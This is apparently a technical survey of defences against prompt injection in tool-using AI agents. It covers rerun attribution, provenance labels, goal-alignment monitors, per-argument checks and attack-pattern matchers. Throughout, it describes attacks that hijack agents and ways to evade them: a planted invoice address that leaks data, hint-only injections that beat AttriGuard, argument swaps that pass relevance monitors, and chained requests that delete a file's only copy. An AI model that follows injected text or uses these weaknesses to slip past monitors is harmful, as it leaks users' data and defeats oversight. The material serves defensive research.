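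Contamination can also arrive as a fact, which leaves no instruction to trace. If an invoice only states that "audit" is the usual contact for disputes, the model may list one instruction, "email the mismatches", which comes from the user, and then fill in the address from the invoice.

### Rerunning the agent with altered text

AttriGuard doesn't rely on the agent's account of itself. It runs the agent a second time with the outside text weakened, and checks whether the agent still makes the same call. He and colleagues define the control effect of outside text on a call *c* as

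*CE*(*c*) = log *p*(*c*) − log *p*₀(*c*)

where *p*(*c*) is the probability of the call given the full context, and *p*₀(*c*) is its probability when the outside text still supplies facts but no longer steers the agent. If an email to "audit" has a probability of 90% with the original invoice and 1% with the weakened one, the effect is log 90, or about 4.5. If the second figure is 88%, the effect is close to zero, and the user's request was probably enough to produce the call. Commercial models don't usually reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard approximates the comparison with a single rerun:

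1. The agent proposes a tool call from the full context.
2. A second model rewrites the newest tool results. It turns structured data into plain sentences and commands into reports, so that "You should send the report" becomes a statement that the text says so. A stronger setting also weakens reasons and justifications.
3. The agent receives the same request and the same history of its own actions, but with the rewritten results, and chooses its next call again.
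4. If the same call appears, it runs. If the agent picks the same tool with different arguments, a judge model compares the versions with the user's task. If the tool doesn't appear at all, AttriGuard blocks the call.

Keeping the history of actions fixed matters because two free runs of the same agent would diverge even without an attack. But it probably also leaves a vulnerability, because an action as defined by He and colleagues can include the agent's reasoning. If the agent has already repeated a planted claim in its own words, that claim would reach the rerun unchanged.

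In the invoice example, the rerun would probably send the report to the user alone. Both versions use `send_email`, so the judge model would have to choose between them. It sees the user's task and the competing calls but not the invoice, so an attacker has less opportunity to mislead it. The attack is harder to stop when the invoice is subtler and gives "audit" as the usual contact. The rewriting preserves facts, so the rerun might well use that address too.

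The success rate of fixed attacks fell to 0% with both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. He and colleagues then gave an automated attacker a description of the defence, feedback on which calls it had blocked, and 200 attempts at each of 61 AgentDojo cases. The attacker succeeded in 4 cases with Gemini and 6 with Llama. Raising the limit to 500 attempts with Gemini produced no more successes.

All the successful attacks aimed to make the agent visit a particular website. The attacker removed everything that looked like a command, until the injection was only a hint that more information was available at the address. Looking for more information is a reasonable sub-goal for many tasks, so the agent also visited the site in the rerun. A better rewriting model wouldn't fix this, because the hint contains no command to weaken.

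### Labelling every block of context

Word matching and reruns both infer where an action came from. A system can instead record this as it runs, by labeling each piece of text with its source and whether that source is trusted. *Agentic AI Defense* (2026) describes a simple version in which everything a tool returns is labeled "untrusted", and untrusted content may not trigger sensitive actions such as sending mail.

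Labels don't depend on how the text is worded. *AIRGuard* (2026) assumes that an injection may look like a routine change of recipient or an audit requirement, and that the model can't reliably tell instructions from data. The note in the invoice fits that description, and its label would be correct however natural the note sounded.

Labels are hard to keep accurate once the agent starts combining texts. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026) uses a standard rule from computer security, under which a new text inherits the labels of everything that went into it. A summary of the conversation would carry the labels of all the messages and tool results it condenses. The labels can therefore only accumulate. After step 2 of the invoice example, everything the agent writes, including the honest report, has an invoice among its sources, so a strict ban on untrusted content in emails would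 stop the task.

A usable system therefore needs separate rules for separate arguments. In the invoice example, the attachment may draw on the invoices, but the recipients must come from the user. Even these rules are too strict for some tasks. *APEX* (2026) describes a user who asks the agent to pay Alice without giving her account number. The agent has to get the number from a tool, and the payment is still authorised. *APEX* also points out that labels have to stay attached to the data when the model summarises or rephrases it, and that the system has to infer which sources are acceptable for each argument. A language model usually has to make that inference too.

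The labels are also only as reliable as the program that assigns them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that an injection could compromise this program and make it mislabel instructions. It proposes using two models, so that the one that reads untrusted content never has permission to call tools.

### How far to trust the results

The table compares the defences on attack success and on harmless tasks completed. Each pair gives the figure without the defence, then with it.

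| Defence | Benchmark and model | Attack success | Harmless tasks completed | Attack adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the request | AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% → 15.2% | 57.6% → 62.0% | No |
| CaMeL | AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% → 0% | 57.6% → 38.0% | No |
| Intent Graph | AgentDojo, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% → 0.3% | 89.7% → 87.6% | No |
| VIGIL | SIREN tool attacks, Qwen3-max | 73.8% → 8.1% | 79.6% → 74.5% | No |
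| VIGIL | AgentDojo attacks in SIREN, Qwen3-max | 38.9% → 0.3% | 79.6% → 74.5% | No |
| IntentGuard | AgentDojo, Qwen3-32B | 72.3% → 9.2% | 77.3% → 77.3% | Yes |
| IntentGuard | Mind2Web (web browsing), Qwen3-32B | 100% → 8.5% | 84.0% → 81.0% | Yes |
| AttriGuard | AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% → 0% | 57.6% → 67.4% | No |
| AttriGuard | 61 AgentDojo cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Not given → 6.6% | Not measured | Yes |

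The last column matters most. Against fixed attacks, most of these defences look nearly perfect. But MELON, an older defence that also reruns the agent, had a 0% attack success rate on the same 61 cases, which rose to 82.0% when He and colleagues adapted the attack to it. IntentGuard's 9.2% is therefore more informative than the Intent Graph's 0.3%, because Kang and colleagues gave their attackers every advantage. The Intent Graph might hold up just as well, but it hasn't been tested under those conditions.

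Differences of a few points in utility mean little, because He and colleagues report that the same agent's results varied somewhat between runs, even at the most repeatable settings. Gemini's larger gain with AttriGuard may come partly from an instruction AttriGuard adds to the agent's prompt to make all independent tool calls in one step. Utility fell slightly when they removed that instruction in a test with GPT-4.1-mini.

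The weakness that AttriGuard's attackers found also appears in SIREN. Lin and colleagues included malicious tools that look useful, such as a file reader that promises to add a summary. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, 38.0% of these attacks got past VIGIL, compared with 1.6% of those that invented a false prerequisite. Re-derivation works well against injections that pull the agent away from the task, but less well against those that offer to help with it.

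### When the to-do list is the task

Suppose a user writes, "Complete the tasks on my to-do list." The agent can derive only one sub-goal from the request alone, which is to read the list. Every later sub-goal comes from the file, so the agent can't re-derive it from the request. If other people can edit the file, an attacker can add an item, and the request will support it exactly as much as the real ones.

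He and colleagues exclude this case from what AttriGuard is meant to handle. Before testing, they removed 4 of AgentDojo's 96 user tasks and 62 of 944 attack cases, either for this reason or because the attack only changed the agent's written answer, so AttriGuard's 0% doesn't cover them. The excluded case includes only requests that let outside content fully determine the harmful action. If a user says to email Alice when a web page is in English and Bob when it isn't, the page legitimately decides between the two, but an email to Carol would still be an attack.

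One reply is to limit the kinds of action in advance. For an accounts employee's list, the goal record might allow edits to spreadsheets and emails to existing contacts, and rule out payments. These limits would block an added item that sends the supplier list to "audit", but they would also block a genuine item such as "pay the courier" and allow an added item that changes a figure in a spreadsheet. *APEX* objects more generally that rules written in advance can't cover the variety of open-ended tasks, and that tightening them until they are safe forbids work the user intended. Such limits reduce the damage an added item can do, but they don't provide a way to distinguish added items from genuine ones.

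The other response is to show the user the items on the list and ask whether they adopt them. Items the user confirms enter the goal record with the user's authority. Kang and colleagues argue that the only secure way to support such tasks is for the user to mark the data as trusted. This question is also better than most approval prompts, because people tend to know what is on their own to-do list and one answer covers many actions.

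The user's adoption has to apply to the items as the user saw them, not to the file. Otherwise an attacker can edit the list after the user approves it. The system should also show the exact text, because a model's summary might omit something. Some items refer to instructions elsewhere, such as "do what Maria asked in her email", and the user needs to adopt those instructions separately when the agent opens the email. When a whole team shares a long list, the user may approve many entries without recognising them.

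*ARGUS* (2026) suggests a middle course, in which outside content can justify an action only through a chain of causes that the system has checked. If the user asks the agent to invite the person named in Bob's message, the message may supply the name, but a web page the agent opens along the way may not. In one of the paper's cases, a malicious transfer looks like part of a payment task, so a limit on the kind of task would allow it, but the evidence for it comes from the wrong source. This rule limits the attacker to the one document the user pointed to. It can't show that the document is genuine, so a to-do list that strangers can edit still needs the user's confirmation.

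### What re-derivation loses

An honest agent also learns things that change what it should do. If one purchase order turns out to be in an archive, searching the archive is a sensible sub-goal, but a strict planner refuses it because no one could have derived it from the employee's request. Lin and colleagues acknowledge a milder form of this problem in VIGIL, whose fixed constraints may not suit tasks where sub-goals emerge from the data.

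Recovery from errors suffers in the same way. In one group of SIREN cases, a tool returns a false error message and recommends a malicious backup tool. With Qwen3-max, CaMeL never used the backup tool, but it completed only 2.0% of the users' tasks, compared with 13.3% for an undefended agent and 14.7% for VIGIL. VIGIL's advantage seems to come from drafting several routes. When Lin and colleagues removed that component, attack success across all the tool attacks hardly changed, but the share of tasks completed fell from 27.5% to 9.1%.

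Long tasks also give a defence more chances to block something harmless. AttriGuard tests every call separately, and some travel tasks in AgentDojo need up to 18 calls. On those tasks, utility with Llama 3.3 70B fell by about 20%, which He and colleagues attribute to the model choosing different calls in the original run and the rerun.

The extra model calls take time and tokens. In tests under attack, He and colleagues measured an average of 11.5 seconds per task for undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash, 32.4 seconds with AttriGuard and 165.5 seconds with CaMeL. AttriGuard roughly doubled Llama's token use. The Intent Graph adds less overhead because ordinary code handles every tool call that follows the plan. Liang and colleagues found that it used an average of 3,857 tokens per task, compared with 12,772 for MELON.

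An operator could save much of this by re-deriving sub-goals only before actions that change something and letting the agent read freely. IPIGuard, another defence that plans in advance, permits unplanned reading. In the tests by He and colleagues, Gemini completed 73.9% of harmless tasks with IPIGuard, nearly twice as many as with CaMeL, and average attack success was 3.4%. But free reading leaves an opening for attacks, as it does with Sapien. Every attack that beat AttriGuard consisted of getting the agent to open a web page.

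## Checking a proposed action against the goal

An alignment check tests whether the tool call the agent has chosen serves the recorded goal, whereas re-derivation works out what the agent should do next.

Before a tool call runs, the monitor receives the goal record, the proposed call with its arguments, and some or all of the trace. Its verdict may be a yes or no, a score, or a choice such as allowing the call, blocking it or asking the user. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) argues that checking the call against the user's goal is a better test than scanning text for injections. An attacker writes the text that a scanner inspects and can disguise the planted task in it, but can't change what the user asked for.

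### What the monitor may read

A monitor that reads tool results has more information about the task, but it is then exposed, like the agent, to any text planted in those results. Task Shield (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2024, *The Task Shield*) gives its checking model much of the conversation, including tool results, and warns it that information from tools may be untrustworthy. AlignmentCheck, part of Meta's open-source safeguards for agents (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025, *LlamaFirewall*), reads the agent's reasoning and tool calls but not the tool results.

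Google's browser agent has a stricter design. A separate model called the User Alignment Critic vets each action before the browser carries it out (Parker, 2025, *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*). The critic receives only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content, so a web page can't influence it directly. Parker accepts that the critic has less context, but argues that its job is also simpler, since it only approves or rejects actions. Google Cloud describes the critic as part of Chrome's auto browse feature and also says that it uses only metadata. Parker doesn't report the critic's error rates.

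The missing context matters more for some tasks than for others. In the invoice example, metadata would be enough to catch the copied address, because the call lists two recipients and the goal record lists one. It wouldn't reveal the bank details, which are inside the attached file. And if the user asks the agent to invite the person named in Bob's message, a monitor without access to the message can't check whether the agent has the right name.

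A monitor can also read a short stretch of the trace. Cong, Qiao and colleagues describe one such system in *IntentGuard*, which is unrelated to the IntentGuard that traces instructions to their source. Their system stores the user's prompt word for word and checks the agent's plan against it. Before each tool call, a model judges the tool alone and then together with the five most recent calls. A planted note that the agent read twenty calls earlier would be outside that window.

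With GPT-4o, this system cut the attack success rate on Agent Security Bench (ASB), a large set of simulated agent tasks, from 71% to about 6%. The attacks in this test were attached to the user's prompt, which the system stores as the goal, so the result may not carry over to instructions planted in documents.

### How relevant a call has to be

Jia and colleagues' definition of alignment, from December 2024, is simple. Task Shield first extracts the instructions in each message, meaning anything that directs the agent to act. The user's instructions form a set *T*. An instruction *e* from the agent or a tool is aligned if it helps achieve at least one of them:

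there is a *t* in *T* for which ContributesTo(*e*, *t*) is true

A tool call counts as an instruction from the agent. The conversation is aligned when all the agent's plans and calls contribute to something the user requested. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how a menu describes the preparation of spaghetti carbonara, and someone has planted a request in the footer for a cost breakdown of every dish. The planted request looks innocent, but it doesn't contribute to anything the user asked for.

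Jia and colleagues considered a yes-or-no answer too rigid in practice, so a language model scores each contribution from 0 to 1. An essential step gets 1. If the user asks for a meeting room, checking which rooms are free scores high because the booking depends on it. Searching recent files for a budget that may not be there gets a medium score. Task Shield then adds up the scores over the user's *n* instructions:

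*C*(*e*) = *c*(*e*, *t*₁) + *c*(*e*, *t*₂) + … + *c*(*e*, *t*ₙ)

It blocks a call only if *C*(*e*) is 0. It then identifies the misaligned step to the agent, repeats the user's goals and lets the agent try again.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, attack success fell from 47.69% to 2.07% against the "Important Instructions" attack, which presents the planted text as a high priority. Utility under attack rose from 50.08% to 69.79%, probably because an agent that ignores the attacker can finish the user's task. The banking tasks had the highest remaining attack success, at 6.25%. Each task was run once, and the undefended figures come from AgentDojo's published results. The drop in attack success is far too large to be chance. Without an attack, the share of tasks completed rose from 69.07% to 73.20%, but that is a difference of four tasks out of 97 and could easily be chance.

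The zero threshold discards most of the information in the scores. No score can be negative, so the sum is 0 only if every score is 0, and a single score of 0.05 has the same effect as a score of 1 for every instruction. A call therefore passes if it is scored as even slightly relevant to one instruction, which is more likely when the request is long. An injected action that also helps with the user's task is even more likely to pass. One of Task Shield's prompts includes a sample answer that gives an instruction it calls "unnecessary or unrelated to achieving the primary task" a score of 0.5, which is high enough to pass.

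In the invoice example, the user instructs the agent to compare the documents and to email the mismatches to the user. Step 5 clearly contributes to the second instruction. A checking model might lower the score to 0.6 because of the extra recipient, but the email would still go out. However, Task Shield's prompt includes a rule that a call should score 0 when its arguments are inconsistent with the task, and Jia and colleagues give the example of an email to Bob that should have gone to Alice. Step 5 is less clear-cut because only one of its two recipients is wrong, so the outcome depends on how the model applies that rule.

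AlignmentCheck is lenient in a similar way. Each time the agent selects an action, a language model receives the user's goal, the agent's earlier reasoning and calls (cut to a fixed length), and the selected action. The prompt also includes a few worked examples (few-shot prompting). The model writes an observation, explains its reasoning and concludes with true or false. Its instructions are to treat an action as aligned when in doubt, and to accept an action that is related to the goal even if it doesn't directly serve it. The model could therefore accept an email that sends the report to both the user and "audit", because the email is related to the goal.

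Agents often take steps that look odd until they work, and a strict monitor would stop many of them, so there is good reason to be lenient. AlignmentCheck works best when the agent leaves the task altogether. In one published trace, a user asks the agent to visit two people's websites and send them feedback. The agent opens the first site and then one the user never mentioned, and the monitor flags the visit to the unmentioned site. The agent's written reasoning can also help, because agents often state why they are doing something, including that a website told them to.

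### What the monitors cost and catch

Using Llama 4 Maverick, AlignmentCheck detected over 83% of hijacked sessions on Meta's own benchmark, with a false-positive rate of 2.5%. On AgentDojo, it cut attack success from 17.6% to 2.9%, but the share of harmless tasks completed also fell, from 47.7% to 43.1%. Adding PromptGuard 2, a small classifier that detects typical jailbreak phrasing, lowered attack success to 1.75% and task completion to 42.7%.

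The AgentDojo test used stored sessions from ten models, so the agents couldn't respond to a flag. Chennabasappa and colleagues counted a harmless session as failed if the monitor flagged any step in it. The drop from 47.7% to 43.1% therefore means AlignmentCheck flagged nearly one in ten of the harmless sessions that had succeeded. That is about four times its false-positive rate on Meta's benchmark. Where attacks are rare, even the lower rate could produce more false alarms than correct ones.

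The check also needs a large model, because small Llama models blocked the attacks but also stopped much of the harmless work. In the published trace, two checks took 0.86 and 1.49 seconds, which would add 17 to 30 seconds to a session of 20 calls. Chennabasappa and colleagues call AlignmentCheck experimental and recommend full checks mainly for agents that handle sensitive data or take critical actions.

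*Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares both monitors with the rule-based defence Progent, using GPT-4o throughout. The table gives average attack success across several fixed attacks, as well as the harmless AgentDojo tasks completed and the time those tasks took relative to an undefended agent.

| Defence | Attack success, AgentDojo | Attack success, ASB | Harmless tasks completed | Time |
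|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.62% | 31.04% | 80.41% | 1.0× |
| Task Shield | 0.94% | 0.32% | 83.51% | 3.5× |
| AlignmentCheck | 1.74% | 13.75% | 77.32% | 2.8× |
| Progent, rules written by hand | 0% | 0% | 72.17% | 0.8× |
| Progent, rules written by a model | 2.72% | 6.30% | 77.32% | 3.3× |

Task Shield's AgentDojo result adds little, because its success rates for the three attacks that Jia and colleagues had tested match theirs to two decimal places and may be the same data. The ASB result is new and strong. AlignmentCheck did much worse on ASB, possibly because it is instructed to accept related actions and ASB's attacks use tools that resemble ones the user might want.

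Task Shield also flagged a large share of harmless actions. The agent still completed the tasks because Task Shield responds to a flag by correcting the agent and letting it continue. The checking model seems to give scores of zero readily, which may explain why such a lenient threshold stopped so many attacks.

Ji, Wang and colleagues report that Task Shield used about 500,000 tokens per task, compared with 8,000 for the undefended agent. That figure is hard to believe, because on banking tasks it would mean using 766,000 tokens in only about one and a half times the undefended agent's running time. Still, the method certainly uses many more tokens than the undefended agent, because every call and result triggers further model queries.

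All the attacks in the table came from fixed templates. Ji, Wang and colleagues then designed an attack that exploits errors of judgement in checking models. It raised attack success nearly fivefold against some of the defences. Jia and colleagues had listed attacks adapted to Task Shield as a weakness but hadn't tested any.

### The right tool with a wrong argument

In step 5 of the invoice example, `send_email` is the right tool, and the user's address and the report both fit the task. Only the copied address fails to serve the goal. A monitor that gives a single verdict on the whole call has to reject it for that one bad value, but a score for overall relevance tends to pass the call because most of its values are good.

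This kind of attack is common in the benchmarks. *Bounded Agents* (2026) found that in 14 (78%) of the AgentDojo cases it analysed, the attacker wanted the same type of action that the user's task required. Ji, Wang and colleagues give an example from IsolateGPT, a defence that makes the agent follow a plan. A user asked the agent to refund 10.00 to a friend, and the plan was to read the recent transactions and then call `send_money`. An injected instruction led the agent to propose a payment of 100.00 to the attacker, and the call went through because `send_money` was the next tool in the plan.

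Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested how much a check on the action alone achieves. On 200 attacks that each changed one argument, a check that compared only the requested action with the tool stopped none. Their own system, IntentFlow, checks every argument separately:

1. A model reads the user's request and writes an intent contract, which lists the action and the values the user authorised, such as recipients, file paths and dates. A directory compiled by hand turns phrases like "my manager" into addresses.
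2. A table gives each argument a role. An argument is authority-bearing if changing it can change whom or what the call reaches, as with the recipient or attachment of an email. The subject and body are content.
3. A program traces each value to its source, which may be the request, an internal document, an injected document, a mixture or unknown. It traces the items in a list one by one.
4. Fixed rules compare each value with the contract and with the sources allowed for its role.

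An argument *a* with the value *v* is safe if it meets both conditions:

IntentAuthorizes(*v*, *a*, *I*) and ProvenanceAllowed(*v*, role(*a*), *P*)

Here *I* is the intent contract and *P* is the policy on sources. The strictest verdict on any argument applies to the whole call, so a correct recipient can't make up for a wrong one. Just before the tool runs, IntentFlow also checks that the call hasn't changed since it was approved.

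For the invoice task, the contract would list the user's address as the only recipient. The "audit" address is in neither the contract nor the request, so the call would fail. Unlike a provenance check, IntentFlow would reject the call even if the address came from the company's own directory. For example, a user might ask for a summary to go to their manager, and the agent might pick the legal team's address from the directory. The source is trusted and nobody has planted anything, but the user didn't authorise that recipient.

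Ameur and colleagues wrote 50 cases of this kind. A provenance check let all 50 through, and IntentFlow blocked them all. A simplified version of CaMeL's check also blocked them all, because it required each value to appear word for word in the request. That requirement also made it refuse 16 of 50 harmless tasks, because people write phrases like "my manager" instead of an address.

IntentFlow let through 24 of the 200 attacks in the main test (12.0%), compared with 101 for provenance alone. None of the 134 attacks on authority-bearing arguments succeeded. The 24 successful attacks all changed content, such as the subject of an email or the text of a file, so an attacker can still put false information into a message that goes to the right person. Similarly, IntentFlow would check which file the agent attaches to the invoice email but not whether the file contains bank details.

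Small programming mistakes can defeat a check at this level. An early version of IntentFlow compared a list of recipients as a single piece of text, so an attacker's address added to the end of a legitimate list passed the check. *The Same Zero* (2026) reports a similar gap in a rule that inspected only fields named recipient, to, account, target and email. The fields in AgentDojo's email tool are named recipients, cc and bcc, so the rule skipped them. Either mistake could have let the invoice attack succeed.

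### When the experimenters supply the labels

Ameur and colleagues also ran IntentFlow with a live agent running on GPT-4o mini, a small model. In 110 attacked tasks, the agent proposed 17 corrupted calls, and IntentFlow blocked them all. It let the agent complete 48 of 50 harmless tasks. With only 17 corrupted calls, the 95% confidence interval for the share blocked extends down to 81.6%. Sixteen of the 17 came from one of the five ways of presenting the attack, so the test provides little evidence about the other four.

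A bigger limitation is that the experimenters specified for IntentFlow what each user had authorised and which documents contained an injection. The table of argument roles was also written in advance. A deployed system would have to work out the user's intent and identify the injections itself, and both are hard. The live test shows that the comparison works when its inputs are correct, but it doesn't measure how often they would be correct in practice.

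The intent label probably matters more for recipients. In the invoice example, the check rejects the "audit" address because the contract doesn't list it, whether or not the system has identified the invoice as malicious. If the model that writes the contract wrongly treated "email me" as permission to contact anyone involved in a dispute, the check might allow the address.

In the version Ameur and colleagues used for the live test, the injection label instead helped determine whether the system blocked an unauthorised value outright or asked the user. The simulated user always answered correctly. Without the labels, some of the 17 calls would presumably have become questions for a person. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts.

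Ameur and colleagues tested two of these steps separately. When GPT-4o mini wrote the contracts for 400 benchmark tasks, none of IntentFlow's decisions changed. They caution that this may only mean the benchmark's requests are easy to interpret. Assigning roles automatically worked less well. On 150 arguments from six outside products, the system missed 25.9% of the authority-bearing ones, and a missed argument skips the strict check. If the system mistook an email's copy field for content, it might let the "audit" address through. They have not yet tested IntentFlow with both contracts and roles automated, so 17 out of 17 is best treated as an upper limit.

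### A model's judgement or a fixed rule

IntentFlow uses a model to read the request, but its final comparison follows fixed rules. Task Shield and AlignmentCheck use a model to judge every call. Fixed rules are much faster. A typical IntentFlow decision takes 64 milliseconds, not counting the time to write the contract, while AlignmentCheck takes around a second.

Overhead rises further when a monitor makes several queries per step. Cong and colleagues estimate that their system makes on the order of *R* × (2 + 2*n*) model queries, where *n* is the number of actions and *R* is the maximum number of times the agent may rewrite its plan. For the five-step invoice example with a limit of two rewrites, that is about 24 queries. Hand-written rules need no model queries while the agent runs, but someone has to write them for each tool and keep them up to date.

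Fixed rules also give the same call the same verdict every time, and an engineer can see why. A model may judge the same call differently on another day. Ameur and colleagues note that hosted models don't always give repeatable output, even when the rest of the experiment is fixed. But fixed rules also repeat their mistakes, and the one that skipped the copy field would have kept skipping it until someone corrected it.

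The two approaches also make different errors. Fixed rules tend to stop more attacks, but they refuse legitimate actions that the people who wrote them didn't anticipate. *NOMOS* (2026) reports that a fixed gate on tool calls cut attack success from 46.5% to zero, but the share of harmless tasks completed fell by 8.3 percentage points. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a list of approved payees blocked a user's first payment to a new one, and the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 100% to 80%. The list prevented no successful attacks in that test, which used 20 pairs of tasks and attacks, because both models resisted every attack without it.

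*The Same Zero* found that a single rule wrongly blocked one action and wrongly allowed another. The rule blocked a payment the user had requested to a new landlord, because the landlord's account wasn't among the six known accounts. It also allowed the agent to change a password, because a password change has no recipient field to check.

A model can take an unusual request into account when judging an action. In an example from Cong and colleagues, a user wants to free up disk space and the agent backs up a temporary folder. A fixed safety rule flags the command as dangerous, but a monitor that has the user's request can recognise the command as part of the task.

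Not all models use this flexibility well. *CT0* (2026) compared two model-based guards with a fixed text-matching rule on 64 attacked AgentDojo sessions and 32 harmless tasks. Without a guard, 16 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 23 of the harmless tasks. The better model let 2 attacks through and the agent completed 22 harmless tasks, while the other let 4 through and the agent completed 13. The fixed rule stopped every attack, but the agent completed 18 of the users' 64 tasks in the attacked sessions, compared with 42 without a guard.

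The largest published figures come from Claude Code, where Anthropic lets a model-based check approve actions in place of the user. According to a summary on the blog gu-log (2026), Anthropic found that the full check wrongly flagged 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls, and missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out and 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had done more than the user intended. The first stage alone missed fewer of both kinds but wrongly flagged 8.5% of calls, so the later stage seems to remove some correct flags along with the false ones. Even at 0.4%, a harmless session of 200 calls would have about a 55% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent.

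The 17% figure is based on only 52 cases, but it probably reflects a real difficulty. An agent that does too much is usually working on the right task, so the monitor has to judge how far the user's permission extends. In August 2026, Anthropic said that the automatic check had matched or beaten manual review on every measure it tested. The company made this assessment itself, and manual review is a weak baseline when users approve 97% of prompts.

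A system can combine fixed rules with a model's judgement by letting the model narrow the permissions the rules allow, but never widen them. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) proposes such a design. If the model misreads the request, it can't authorise anything the rules forbid, but it may still allow something the user didn't want. Suppose the accounts agent's rules allow outside email but forbid changes to suppliers' payment details. If the model failed to limit the recipients to the user, the agent still couldn't change the payment details, but it would send the copy to "audit".

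## Matching a sequence of actions against attack patterns

If the goal record is too loose, or if the person giving the instructions is the attacker, a harmful action can pass an alignment check because it serves the recorded goal. Sequence matching can still flag the action because it checks for known attack patterns and doesn't use the goal record.

### Chains that turn harmful at the last step

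In *STAC*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) built attacks from tool calls that look harmless until the last one. In one example, a user asks an agent to compress a patent application into a ZIP file to save space, then to delete the original because the ZIP file holds the same content. Finally, the user says disk space is running low and asks the agent to clear out the ZIP files, and the agent deletes the only remaining copy of the application.

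The researchers tested 483 cases, with chains of two to six planned calls, on eight models released in 2024 and 2025. The models hardly ever refused. With up to three attempts at the last step, the attacks succeeded in 91.2% of cases on average, and in more than 90% for seven of the models. The rate was 77.8% for the eighth, Magistral-Small, which sometimes wasn't capable enough to carry out the harmful request.

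The chain contributes less than these figures suggest. Li and colleagues wrote the earlier steps into the conversation history, so the tested agents only had to decide whether to take the last one. In 390 of the cases, they also tried a single request with the same aim and no history. It succeeded 72.8% of the time, compared with 95.1% for the full chain, so agents often did the harmful thing simply because a user asked. The attackers also knew all the tools and data in the simulated environments. With real file and browser tools, and an attacker who knew only what the tools could do, success against GPT-4.1 fell to 35.5%. In that setting, though, attacks without a planned chain succeeded only 12.5% of the time.

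Li and colleagues tested five defences with GPT-4.1, all applied through the agent's prompt. Without a defence, attacks succeeded in 93.4% of cases by the third attempt. Marking the user's text with special characters (92.5%) and listing ten kinds of failure to avoid (93.2%) made almost no difference, and asking the agent to summarise the user's intent so far helped a little (87.0%). An instruction to weigh harms against benefits before each call cut first-attempt success from 87.4% to 58.6%, but the attacker then reworded the request and reached 86.7%. ToolShield, which adds guidelines learned from earlier attacks, had the lowest final attack success rate, at 78.1%.

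None of these defences was a separate monitor. Li and colleagues treat the prompts about the whole conversation as stand-ins for a separate monitor, and conclude that reasoning about the sequence isn't enough. The evidence for this conclusion is weak because the attacker is talking to the same model that does the reasoning. In every case the user is the attacker, so a record of the user's goal would contain the attacker's own request.

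### How a matcher works

A matcher has four parts:

1. **Classes.** It sorts each tool call by what the call does: read, write, execute a program, send something out, or configure (change settings).
2. **Session state.** It carries information from one call to the next, such as which data the agent has touched, which permissions it has gained and which attempts the monitor has refused.
3. **Patterns.** Each pattern describes a harmful sequence in terms of the classes and the state.
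4. **A window.** This sets how many recent calls the matcher considers together.

In the invoice example, the matcher would build up its state like this.

| Call | Class | What the state gains |
|---|---|---|
| `list_invoices` | Read | The agent has seen company records |
| `read_invoice` | Read | Suppliers' bank details; text written by outsiders |
| `read_purchase_orders` | Read | The company's orders |
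| `create_file` | Write | A file that contains data from the invoices and orders |
| `send_email` (proposed) | Send | The file would go to two addresses |

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision* writes its patterns in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), the rule that an agent may give a refund only after a policy check is

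(¬refund U check) ∨ G ¬refund

where ¬ means "not", U means "until", ∨ means "or" and G means "always". Either there is no refund until a check has taken place, or there is never a refund. The paper's system, ContrAgent, turns each rule into a small state machine that updates after every call. Another of its rules requires fresh confirmation before the agent sends anything if it has read untrusted content. Agent-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), checks rules about order while the model is still writing the call.

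ContrAgent caught the violation in each of four short traces, one for each type of rule, while a guard that checked one call at a time caught none. The guard couldn't have caught them, because every call in those traces also occurs in a permitted trace. The test illustrates what a per-call filter can't express, but it doesn't measure how often real attacks take this form.

A rule that checks only the order of actions can match harmless sequences. For example, a read-then-send rule might match whenever the agent reads private data at step *i* and sends a message at a later step *j*, with *j* − *i* at most 5. If an accounts agent reads the invoices and then emails a colleague about a meeting time, this rule matches even though the email contains no invoice data. A rule that also tracks data flow would not match, because it requires the message to contain data from step *i*.

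To track data flow, a system has to store values and compare them across calls. Sapien does this with an extended form of regular expressions, a standard notation for text patterns. Its rules describe the sequences of calls a task permits, and allow a new call only if the trace including that call could be the start of a permitted sequence. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) uses a notation that can apply a rule to each object separately. One such rule requires approval for an object before any irreversible action on it, so approval to delete one file wouldn't cover another.

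Another form of tracking marks everything that may have influenced the agent. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested a "toxic flow" rule, which lets the agent read any file but blocks an email once both untrusted input and sensitive data are in its context. The rule stopped the theft in all five trials, whereas an instruction not to leak data failed in all five. But like a strict ban on untrusted content in emails, the rule would block the legitimate invoice report too.

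Most of the attacks in this literature follow one of three patterns:

- **Data leaving.** The agent reads private data and sends it somewhere it shouldn't go. The state has to hold the data the agent has touched.
- **Privileges rising.** The agent gains permissions in small steps until it can do something the user or operator would have refused at the start. The state has to hold the permissions gained so far, because each new one may be a normal request.
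- **Movement to another system.** The agent uses access to one system to reach or alter another. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, gives the example of credentials that an attacker obtains through a messaging tool and then uses with a cloud service.

Harmless work can produce all three. An agent that sets up accounts for a new employee collects permissions, and one that installs software on a server moves between systems. To tell such work from an attack, a matcher needs the content of calls as well as their metadata, since *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) found that metadata alone was insufficient for detection.

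### Testing session memory

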